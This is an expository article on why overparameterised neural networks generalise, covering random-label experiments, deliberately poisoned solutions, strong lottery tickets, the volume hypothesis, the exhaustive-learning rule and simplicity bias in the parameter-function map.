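# The density and the existence of generalising solutions in neural network loss landscapes

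## Many weight settings fit the same data, and only some generalise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing weights that make the function give the right outputs on a collection of examples. In a large network, many different weight settings fit the examples perfectly, and two such settings can disagree on almost all other inputs. Yet the networks that ordinary training produces usually generalise, meaning that they also do well on new examples. Researchers disagree about how much of this success depends on how common the generalising settings are, and how much on the training procedure, which may find such settings even if they are rare.

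### Weights, loss and training

Image classification is the usual test case. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, contains 60,000 small colour photographs, each belonging to one of ten classes such as cats, ships or airplanes. A classifier network passes a photograph's pixel values through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, most commonly the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer outputs a probability for each class. Training changes only the weights, not the architecture, which is the number, size and wiring of the layers.

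A network with two weights corresponds to a point on a sheet of paper, one weight being the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. A network with a million weights corresponds in the same way to a point in a space of a million dimensions, the parameter space. Every point in that space is one complete network. The training loss gives each point a height. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy,

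$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(x_i, y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $p_\theta(x_i, y_i)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label $y_i$ of example $x_i$. An example contributes nothing to the sum when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. Low ground therefore consists of networks that fit the data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, pictures training as a ball rolling over this landscape. In a convex landscape, shaped like a single bowl, the ball reaches the lowest point from anywhere. The landscapes of neural networks are generally not convex, and where the ball comes to rest can depend on where it started.

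Training starts from an initialisation, normally a random draw of all the weights. Most training then uses some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the direction in which the loss on that batch rises most steeply, moves the weights a small step the opposite way, and repeats with another batch. One pass through all the training data is called an epoch.

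Experimenters want a network that does well on new data, so they hold some examples back from training. In CIFAR-10 they train on 50,000 photographs and test on the other 10,000. Accuracy on the test data estimates how well the network would do on further photographs from the same source. A solution is a setting of all the weights that gives zero training error or a training loss below a stated threshold. A generalising solution also does well on data not used in training. Generalisation is a matter of degree, and test accuracy measures it.

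Modern networks are mostly overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than training examples, often many times more. Many different weight settings can then fit the same data, even in a model with only two weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits this example exactly, so there are infinitely many solutions, which form a straight line in the plane. These solutions can give different predictions on other inputs. On the new input (1, −1), the pair (1, 1) predicts 0, while the pair (5, −3) predicts 8. If the correct answer is 0, only (1, 1) generalises, although both pairs are solutions.

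The toy model also shows that the starting point alone can determine whether training reaches a good solution or a bad one. Because the two input values of the training example are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount. Training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while training from (4, −4) with the same data, loss and optimiser ends at (5, −3).

### Networks that can fit anything

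Classical statistical learning theory links good performance on new data to limits on what a model can fit. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory bounds the gap between training error and true error for a whole class of functions at once. The bound is useful only if the class's capacity, roughly its ability to match any labelling of the examples, is low. Large networks have far too many weights for their capacity to be low. The classical explanation could still hold if SGD explores only a modest part of what the architecture can express, because the effective capacity would then be small.

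Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this hope in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the training set with a random one, so that a photograph of a ship might be labelled "frog" and the labels had no relation to the images. They then trained standard architectures on this data with the same optimiser settings as before. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, without any added regularisation (techniques meant to discourage overfitting).

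| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

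All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. On random labels they came within a percentage point of that, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% test accuracy. The networks also fitted the training data when random noise replaced the images. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

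If SGD could reach only a modest class of functions, it should have had a high training error on random labels. Its training error was low, so at least the simplest explanation based on small effective capacity fails. Ease of fitting can't explain good generalisation either, because networks fit random labels, which offer nothing to generalise, nearly as easily as true ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) therefore points out that a proof that SGD always reaches low training loss would not, on its own, tell us much about why the resulting network does well on test data. The question remains open after a decade of work. Many researchers have since argued that training favours simple solutions, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data in the way that classical theorems link the capacity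 of a model class to that performance.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network needs surprisingly few weights to fit arbitrary labels. A two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can match any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto distinct points on a line. It then gives each example its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that example's position, so that the unit is active for that example and all later ones, but not for earlier ones. One can then set the output weights in order. The first makes the first example right, the second corrects the second example without changing the output for the first, and so on. The $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights account for the remaining $2n$.

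The theorem implies that a network can fit the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly and still misclassify every test image. To see this, take all 60,000 images together, with correct labels on the training images and wrong labels on the test images. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so 123,072 weights are enough to fit this combined set, less than a tenth of the number in the small Inception network. However, the construction is artificial, and it does not show whether the architectures people actually use have such solutions anywhere near the region where training takes place. The random-label experiment does not show this either, because a network that has memorised random labels fits a different training set and is not a solution for the original one.

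### Poisoned solutions

Wu, Zhu and E (2017), in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*, noticed that ordinary training seldom produces solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly. They searched for such solutions deliberately by adding misleading "attack" examples to the training set, and believed they were the first to find them. They trained a 12-layer network with about 18,000 weights on five noisy points from a cubic curve. Ordinary training gave a sensible smooth line, while training with attack data gave a network that passed through the same points but swung wildly between them.

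Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, turned the idea into a systematic search. They began from a comparison on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 network with 269,722 weights and a linear model with 298,369, which worked on pixel values and products of pairs of pixels, both fitted the training set perfectly, yet the network scored 92% on the test data and the linear model 49%. Perhaps, they reasoned, networks do well because bad solutions are rare and lie far from where training starts. To find out, they minimised a poisoned loss:

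$$L(\theta) = \frac{1-\beta}{|D_t|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t} -\log p_\theta(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} -\log\bigl[1-p_\theta(x,y)\bigr].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the training set $D_t$. The second covers a poison set $D_p$ of further examples from the same source, with the logarithm reversed so that the term is near zero when the network gives the correct label a probability near zero. The number $\beta$ is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set. A network with enough weights can drive both terms to zero. The result is called a poisoned solution, a network that classifies all the training data correctly but has learned to misclassify everything else.

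Their first task was the "swiss roll", in which a network must separate two classes of points that wind around each other in spirals. Huang and colleagues trained a network with ordinary SGD and saved its weights after every tenth epoch. From each saved point they started a second run on the poisoned loss, and every run found a bad solution nearby, with near-perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, where chance is 50%. Ordinary SGD reached perfect training accuracy and 98.5% test accuracy. Huang and colleagues displayed the solutions with t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional points onto a page and keeps neighbours together but distorts distances, so the plot does not measure how close the solutions are.

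The same method worked on SVHN, a harder dataset of photographed house numbers. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice from the same initial weights with the same settings, once normally and once with poison. Both runs ended at 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the normal run and 28.2% for the poisoned one, still well above chance for ten digits. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) have since built poisoned solutions for CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*.

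These examples prove that bad solutions exist, but they are much weaker evidence about what training is likely to do. The search for poisoned solutions uses a second set of labelled examples and a loss that explicitly rewards mistakes, and ordinary training has neither. Huang and colleagues themselves think SGD avoids bad solutions because the regions around them have far less volume than those around good ones. However, SGD can reach a bad solution without being trained to give wrong answers on extra data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019), networks trained first on random labels generalised poorly even after further training on the true labels.

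### Better solutions than training finds

Ordinary training does not find the best solutions either. Training on more data easily produces better ones. A network that classifies a large training set perfectly also classifies every subset of it perfectly, so it is a solution for each subset too, although ordinary training on the subset alone could not have found it.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, trained networks of different widths to tell apart two classes, such as the digits 0 and 7 from MNIST or birds and ships from CIFAR-10, using at most a few dozen examples. SGD generalised worse in the narrow networks. Their narrowest version of LeNet, an early image-recognition architecture, had a sixth of the original width in its convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, and a twenty-fourth in the others. It could still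 fit any labels they tried on up to 32 MNIST or 24 CIFAR-10 examples. When they trained their narrowest networks on 400 examples, the networks fitted all the training data and generalised well. This shows that the narrow networks had good weights, but SGD did not converge to them from the smaller sets. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a different optimiser could, and whether the trend towards larger networks is partly due to the optimisers in use.

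Fan and colleagues found the same pattern with more data. They trained networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images, on 10% of them and on 1%. All three networks had low loss on the 1% sample, but the two trained on more data were far more accurate on test images. Training on the 1% sample never produced a network like the other two.

Some networks that fit a training set do little better than guessing on unseen data. Running SGD on that set finds networks that generalise better than these, but other networks that fit the set generalise much better still. The weights of these better networks exist in parameter space however much data there is. Extra training examples rule out other weights that fit the smaller set, and they change the loss landscape on which SGD runs.

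### Why existence theorems do not settle frequency

Another line of work proves in general that good weight settings exist, without training any weights. Deleting some connections from a network with random weights sets those weights to zero and leaves the rest at their random values. The pattern of deletions is called a mask. A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork that already performs well with its remaining random weights. The name comes from Frankle and Carbin's weaker lottery ticket hypothesis, that a random network contains small subnetworks that perform well after training.

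Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, conjectured that every sufficiently large random network contains a strong ticket. They argued that if a given subnetwork has probability $q$ of being a strong ticket, and there are $S$ subnetworks, the probability that none of them is one is roughly $(1-q)^S$. However small $q$ is, $S$ grows so fast with the width of the network that this probability goes to zero. The formula treats subnetworks as independent even though they share weights, and Ramanujan and colleagues offer it only as intuition.

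Even if taken only as intuition, the argument illustrates how good subnetworks can exist and still be rare. A network with 1,000 weights has $2^{1000}$ subnetworks, or about $10^{301}$. If the probability $q$ that a random subnetwork is good were $10^{-100}$, a good one would almost certainly exist, but someone drawing masks at random would need around $10^{100}$ attempts to find it.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved that for any target network with suitably bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of twice the depth contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error $\epsilon$ of the target's on every input of bounded size. The width their proof required grows polynomially with the size of the target and $1/\epsilon$. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*,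 showed that the random network need only be wider than the target by a logarithmic factor. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, extended the theory to transformers, the architecture behind language models, but without normalisation layers.

The improvement by Pensia and colleagues comes from adding random numbers together. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.3, and we want to approximate it with random numbers between −1 and 1. Getting a single number within 0.001 of 0.3 takes on the order of a thousand draws. But twenty draws have $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million, and their sums spread over a range only a few units wide. On average, a few hundred of these sums fall within 0.001 of the target. A suitable subset therefore almost certainly exists, but a subset picked at random works only about once in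 2,400 tries. For a target with 1,000 weights, each with its own twenty random numbers, a random mask would get all of them right with a probability below one in $10^{3000}$.

This calculation counts only the masks that reproduce one particular target weight by weight, and other masks might also do well. The theorems don't show whether the true proportion of masks that do well is high or low. The result of Pensia and colleagues covers all target networks of a given shape with bounded weights at once, so a random network that contains a copy of a good solution also contains a copy of any poisoned network that meets the same bounds. The result therefore doesn't show which kind is more common.

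Strong tickets are hard to find without a search. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) are confident that strong tickets exist and see extracting them as the real difficulty. They deleted 90% of the weights of small random networks and tested the networks on FashionMNIST, a ten-class collection of clothing images. Random masks gave 8.9% accuracy, which is about the level of guessing. Masks from edge-popup, a method by Ramanujan and colleagues that scores every connection and adjusts the scores by gradient descent, gave 77.7% with the same proportion deleted. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient algorithm can find the best subnetwork in every case.

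Three questions therefore need separate answers. The first is existence, or whether any solutions generalise. The networks described above have some that do, along with others that generalise poorly. The second is density, the share of all solutions that generalise. The third is reachability, or whether, and how often, a given optimiser starting from a given initialisation ends at a solution that generalises.

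## What it means for generalising solutions to be common or rare

A network's weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many generalising solutions and usually infinitely many that generalise poorly. We therefore have to compare their volumes instead of counting them. Measuring volume requires a weight prior, a probability distribution over weights that sets how much each region of parameter space contributes. Researchers usually choose a uniform distribution between fixed limits or a Gaussian centred on zero.

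### Density

Let $a(w)$ be the true accuracy of the network with weights $w$, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an unlimited supply of new examples. The density of solutions with accuracy at least $q$ is

$$D(q) = \frac{P(w \text{ fits the training data and } a(w) \ge q)}{P(w \text{ fits the training data})},$$

where both probabilities refer to a random draw of $w$ from the weight prior. A procedure called guess and check gives this ratio a concrete meaning. It draws all the weights at random, discards them if the network makes a training error, and repeats until a network fits. $D(q)$ is the probability that this network has accuracy $q$ or better. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used guess and check as a substitute for training.

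Whether most solutions generalise depends on $q$, the accuracy a solution must reach to count as generalising. If every solution has an accuracy between 60% and 70%, the density is 100% at $q = 0.6$ and zero at $q = 0.8$. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) avoid choosing a threshold by estimating a density of states, which measures how much parameter space has each combination of training and test accuracy. They then find the test accuracy that takes up the most volume among networks with perfect training accuracy, and compare it with the test accuracy that SGD reaches.

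How common solutions are also depends on what counts as fitting the training data. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the exact solutions form a line, which has no area. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, therefore count a network as a solution if all its outputs on the training data lie within a small tolerance of the correct values, and they draw its weights uniformly between $-M$ and $M$. In classification, requiring only correct labels gives the solutions some volume, but a stricter limit on the loss selects different networks. In their slides *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues report that among networks with 100% training accuracy, those with lower loss generalised better. They first rescaled the weights of each layer to a standard size. Without this step, multiplying a correct classifier's weights by a large number could make its loss arbitrarily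 low.

### Rare among all networks, common among solutions

Both probabilities in the definition can be tiny while their ratio is large. Suppose one weight setting in $10^{12}$ fits the training data, and 90% of the settings that fit also generalise. Generalising solutions are then extremely rare among all weight settings, but their density is 90%.

For real networks the absolute figures are far smaller. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated that a random draw from its initialisation distribution has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving a network with nearly the same output probabilities as the trained model. Nobody will find the trained model by guessing, but the estimate doesn't measure density, because it leaves out the volume of other networks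 that fit the training data equally well.

Absolute rarity limits what experimenters can measure. If random networks assigned labels as if by coin flip, only one in $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, would fit 32 examples from two classes. Each further example would double the expected number of draws needed to find one that fits, regardless of what fraction of the fitting networks generalise.

### How the prior changes the answer

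In the two-weight model, the weights of a solution must add up to 2. Let us allow a very small error in that sum and say that a solution generalises if its prediction on the new input (1, −1) is within 1 of the correct answer, 0. This means that the two weights must differ by at most 1. The density then depends heavily on the prior:

| Weight prior | Share of solutions that generalise |
|---|---|
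| Uniform between −2 and 2 | 50% |
| Uniform between −10 and 10 | 5.6% |
| Uniform between −100 and 100 | 0.5% |
| Gaussian with standard deviation 1 | 52% |

The model, data and target are the same in every row. Wider limits include more solutions with large weights of opposite sign, which generalise badly. Without limits, the solutions have infinite volume and the share that generalises shrinks to zero, so removing the limits doesn't give a neutral answer either.

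Large networks have the same problem. Scherlis and Belrose found that some pixels in a dataset of handwritten digits were never used, so changing the weights attached to them did not affect the network's behaviour on that dataset. The region of equivalent networks therefore extends infinitely far in those directions. They recommend measuring a region's volume as its probability under the distribution used to initialise the network, which makes every volume finite. Fan and colleagues point out that ReLU networks have another family of duplicates, because multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the function unchanged. A Gaussian prior assigns higher density to the duplicates without very large weights.

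Even a uniform prior depends on how we parameterise the network. Suppose we store a weight $w$ as the cube of another number, $w = u^3$. The network can still compute the same functions. But if $w$ is uniform between −1 and 1, it falls within 1/8 of zero with probability 1/8, whereas if $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1, that probability is 1/2. Solutions with small weights would gain volume only because we changed the parameterisation. Any claim about density is therefore relative to an architecture, a parameterisation and a prior. The initialisation distribution is not an arbitrary choice of prior, because training starts there.

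### The exhaustive-learning rule

Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, found a simple way to predict how density changes as the training set grows. The textbook by Hertz, Krogh and Palmer gives the derivation. Before looking at any training data, sort all weight settings by their true accuracy $g$, and let $p(g)$ be the share of the prior with each accuracy. A network with accuracy $g$ gives the right answer on a randomly chosen example with probability $g$. It is right on all of $n$ independently chosen examples with probability $g^n$. On average over training sets, the networks that have accuracy $g$ and fit all the examples therefore make up $p(g)\,g^n$ of the prior. Dividing by the total for all accuracies gives their expected share of the solutions:

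$$p_n(g) \approx \frac{p(g)\,g^n}{\sum_{g'} p(g')\,g'^{\,n}}.$$

Each new training example rules out a larger fraction of the bad networks than of the good ones. But the proportion of good networks before training still matters, because a large group of mediocre networks can outnumber a tiny group of excellent ones even after many examples.

Suppose a task has two classes, and random weights give only three kinds of network. A share of 0.000001 is always right, a share of 0.001 is right 90% of the time, and all the rest are right half the time. The rule gives the following:

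| Training examples | Share of the prior that fits | Solutions with $g = 0.5$ | Solutions with $g = 0.9$ | Solutions with $g = 1$ | Average accuracy of a random solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 73.6% | 26.3% | 0.08% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.00012 | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 89.8% |
| 50 | 0.0000062 | under 0.1% | 83.7% | 16.3% | 91.6% |
| 66 | 0.0000020 | under 0.1% | 48.8% | 51.2% | 95.1% |
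| 100 | 0.0000010 | under 0.1% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

Perfect networks exist however many training examples there are, and their volume stays the same. But with 20 examples, guess and check would almost always return a network with 90% accuracy. Perfect networks become the majority of those that fit the data only at about 66 examples, when enough of the others have been eliminated. If their prior share were a thousand times smaller, this would happen at about 132 examples. Each tenfold reduction in the prior share adds about 22 examples in this case.

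Bilbro and Van den Bout (1992), in *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory*, also found that the influence of the prior fades with more data. They applied a more general version of the rule to small models with 20 parameters and skewed the prior towards poor models. Beyond 20 examples, the skew changed the height of the predicted learning curve but barely changed its shape. In a large network, however, the prior shares of two groups may differ by a factor with thousands of digits, and reversing their order may then take an enormous amount of data.

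The formula also leaves out the variation between training sets of the same size. The average volume $p(g)\,g^n$ is exact, but the average share of the solutions is not exactly the ratio of the average volumes. Suppose that all the weight settings with 90% accuracy compute the same function. With 20 examples, that function fits the whole training set with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, and its weights then make up 99.8% of the solutions. In the other 88% of training sets it makes at least one mistake, so none of its weights are solutions, and the perfect networks and the coin-flippers divide the solutions about equally. The average share of the 90% group is therefore 12%, whereas the table gives 98%. The table's figure is accurate only if the group contains many functions that make different mistakes, so that about the same volume remains whichever examples are drawn. Hertz and colleagues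 state the corresponding assumption, that the remaining volume varies little between training sets, and expect it to hold while the training set is small compared with the number of possible inputs.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the rule on networks small enough for a computer to go through the possible weights. Hertz and colleagues describe the task as deciding whether a string of 9 to 11 bits contained two or more separate runs of ones. The predicted learning curve had the same shape as the directly calculated one, with some differences caused by accumulated numerical error.

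The rule also predicts how the average error falls in the last stage of learning. It falls exponentially if there is a gap between perfect networks and the next best, as in the example above, and roughly as $1/n$ if there isn't. For instance, if all accuracies between 0 and 1 have equal prior shares, the average error is exactly $1/(n+2)$.

Cohn and Tesauro, in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?*, looked for these two patterns in networks trained by gradient descent. The error fell exponentially when the network had to decide whether more than half of 50 binary inputs were 1. It fell as $1/n$ when the inputs were real numbers between 0 and 1 and the network had to decide whether their sum was more than 25. However, preliminary evidence suggested that there was no gap in the prior for the binary task. Cohn and Tesauro suspected that training might avoid the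 nearly perfect networks, which would create a gap that the prior does not contain. Otherwise, they wrote, either the theory does not apply to training by gradient descent or something else produces the exponential curve. Hertz and colleagues had a related worry that a training run follows a path through parameter space and may favour some regions over others, while the rule describes a random draw from all solutions.

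We also can't work out $p(g)$ for a given architecture from the rule. Suppose a network has 30 binary inputs and one binary output, and random weights produce every possible function equally often. After 1,000 different examples, $2^{2^{30}-1000}$ functions still fit. For each unseen input, exactly half of them give the right answer, so a random solution does no better than a coin flip on new data. According to *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, a network that is truly general in this way would need to be trained on all the possible data. For a random solution to generalise from less, the prior must favour a subset of functions that includes the correct one.

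### Three claims called the volume hypothesis

In 2017, Wu and colleagues proposed an early version of the volume hypothesis, though it concerned starting points rather than solutions. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which training leads to it. They proposed that the basins of good solutions have far more volume than those of bad ones, so a random start almost always leads to a good solution. As evidence, they trained two image classifiers from four different random initialisations, with six runs each, and every setting gave good results. But six runs are too few to show such a large difference in volume, because six good runs in a row would still happen 18% of the time if a quarter of all starting points led to bad solutions.

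Huang and colleagues argued that good solutions lie in flat low-loss regions, where the weights can move further before the training loss rises, and that a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume in many dimensions. If one region is twice as wide as another in each of 100 directions, it has $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, times the volume.

The name "volume hypothesis" comes from Chiang and colleagues, who proposed that neural networks generalise because good solutions take up more volume, not because gradient descent is specially biased towards them. Later authors have used the name for different claims. Pakman and colleagues use it to refer to the total volume of all generalising solutions, and note that others have defined the hypothesis in terms of individual low-loss regions. Local volume is the size of the region around one trained network in which its loss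 or behaviour stays nearly the same. Scherlis and Belrose, and Fan and colleagues, add the claim that the optimiser tends to end up in large regions.

Generalising solutions can have the larger total volume even when the local volume around each one is smaller than around solutions that generalise badly. For example, a landscape with 100 weights might have one wide region of solutions that generalise badly, and many narrow regions, each half as wide in every direction, whose solutions generalise well. The wide region is $2^{100}$ times larger than each narrow one. But if there are $10^{31}$ narrow regions, they contain 89% of the total volume, and guess and check will usually return a network that generalises. With $10^{29}$ narrow regions, their share drops to 7%. Fan and colleagues similarly note that individual solutions can have small volumes as long as enough distinct solutions generalise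 similarly well. Comparing the volumes around two trained networks therefore can't establish density unless we also know how many regions of each kind there are.

Part of that number comes from symmetry. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, doesn't change what a network computes, so a layer of 512 different units can appear in $512!$ orders, or more than $10^{1166}$. This factor is the same for every network of that shape whose units all differ, so it cancels when we compare two such networks. The number of solutions not related by symmetry remains, and it is much harder to estimate.

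The claim about the optimiser also has stronger and weaker versions. In the strongest version that Scherlis and Belrose describe, training acts like a random draw in which each weight setting has a probability proportional to its prior density times $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss. They think this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training samples fairly between basins, even if it is biased within each one. According to a blog post by EleutherAI, Scherlis and Belrose's research group, the odds of ending in one region instead of another roughly follow the ratio of their volumes. In the post's experiments, networks with two different activation functions had similar local volumes, but one type learned to generalise on modular addition more often, so local volume did not predict the outcome of training, at least in that setting.

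In the two-weight model, gradient descent never changes the difference between the weights, so how often it reaches a generalising solution depends on the initialisation. If the starting weights are uniform between −10 and 10, training ends at a generalising solution in 9.75% of runs, compared with 5.6% for guess and check with the same prior. If they are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, training always ends at one. If they are independent Gaussians of equal spread, training succeeds as often as guess and check, because the difference between such weights is independent of their sum. The optimiser and model are the same in all three cases, but training reaches solutions in proportion to their volume only with the Gaussian initialisation.

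### The tautology objection

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is a poor basic explanation of generalisation because it is "either tautological or ill-defined". Whether a network generalises depends on the correct answers for new data, and the training set alone does not determine them. They prefer to start from simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. One can define this tendency without referring to the correct answers.

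The objection that volume is ill-defined is correct when the target is unspecified. In the two-weight model, if the correct answer for the new input were 8 instead of 0, (5, −3) would generalise and (1, 1) would not, even with the same training example. In a task with two classes, each solution's accuracy on the unseen inputs is 50% when averaged over every possible labelling of those inputs. No architecture can therefore make generalising solutions common for all targets. Once we fix the target and the source of the data, however, the density has a definite value, and Pakman and colleagues themselves estimate it for small networks.

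Whether the explanation is a tautology depends on what it is supposed to explain. For guess and check it is one, because "a random solution usually generalises" and "most solutions generalise" mean the same thing. The version by Wu and colleagues is nearly one too. If a basin contains exactly the starting points that lead to good solutions, saying that this basin is large only restates that training usually succeeds. But the claim that SGD generalises because most solutions do could be false. If SGD regularly found networks with 95% accuracy while random solutions had 60%, volume could not account for the difference.

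Even if the two agreed, we would still need to explain why good solutions have so much volume, and to avoid circularity the explanation must rest on facts other than test performance. Madhow and Wang give such an explanation. They prove that if a small network can reproduce the target, a random solution in a larger network is likely to generalise once there is enough data, because the large network can imitate the small one in a vast number of ways. The amount of data required grows with the size of the small network. Their premise concerns only the target and the architecture, and it may not hold for every target.

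Simplicity bias, unlike the volume of generalising solutions, can be defined without reference to the target function, but it explains generalisation only when the target is simple in the sense the architecture favours. A prior that strongly favours simple functions makes a random solution generalise when the target is simple, but can make it generalise badly when the target is complex.

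## Why simple functions take up more of parameter space

Test accuracy depends only on the function a network computes, that is, on the output it gives for each input. Guess and check draws weights, however, so it returns a function more often if more weight settings produce it. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, describe this with the parameter-function map, which takes each weight setting $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes. The prior probability of a function is the chance of hitting it with one random draw from the weight prior:

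$$P(f) = P(f_\theta = f).$$

Guess and check returns each function $f$ that fits the training data with probability proportional to $P(f)$. The training data rule out the functions that don't fit, and the architecture and the weight prior determine how common each remaining function is among the solutions.

### Counting weight settings

The parameter-function map is many-to-one, so different parameter settings can produce the same function. Some of these duplicates come from swapping hidden units, and others come from hidden units that have no effect. Simple functions have more duplicates of this second kind.

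Take a network with a single input $x$ and two hidden ReLU units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by its incoming weight, applies the ReLU and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of the two results. If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 weight settings but only 13 different functions:

| Functions | Hidden units needed | Number of such functions | Weight settings for each |
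|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| The ReLU of $x$ or of $-x$, with either sign | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| $x$, $-x$, the absolute value of $x$, and its negative | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Twice one of the one-unit functions | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Eight of the 13 functions (62%) need both units, but weights picked at random produce one of these eight only 15% of the time. When a function needs only one unit, the other can be switched off in any of five ways. For instance, if its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weight can take any value.

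The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose a network has 10 inputs and 20 hidden units, and each of its 220 weights is again −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only two units, we can fix their 22 weights and set the outgoing weights of the other 18 units to zero. The 180 incoming weights of those 18 units are then free, so at least $3^{180}$, or about $10^{86}$, weight settings give the same function. If the function needs three units, this lower bound is $3^{170}$. Each further unit the function needs divides the bound by $3^{10}$, or 59,049.

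### Measuring the bias

This count is only a lower limit, and complex functions might have many weight settings for some other reason, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated $P(f)$ by sampling. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 zeros and ones describes each function. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them.

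Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared very often, whereas almost certainly none would have appeared twice if all functions were equally likely. The $r$-th most frequent function had a probability close to $1/(89r)$, which is about 1 in 89,000 for the thousandth. If this formula holds for the whole ranking, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Switching between Gaussian and uniform weights, or changing their spread, made little difference.

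All the frequent functions were simple. The ideal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the function's string of outputs. Nobody can compute it in general, so researchers use approximations such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string consists of repeating patterns that a compression program can exploit. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected the result because of a general bound on maps from inputs to outputs:

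$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate complexity of $f$, and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the architecture but not on the function.

The bound holds because a frequent function has a short description. At most a thousand functions can have a probability of 1/1000 or more, so anyone who knows the architecture can rank the functions by probability and identify each of these by its rank, which takes only ten bits. A complex function has no description that short, so it must be rarer. The argument doesn't show that any function is frequent, since a network that produced all functions equally often would also satisfy the bound. The evidence that some functions are frequent comes from the sampling experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that simpler functions tended to be more probable in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

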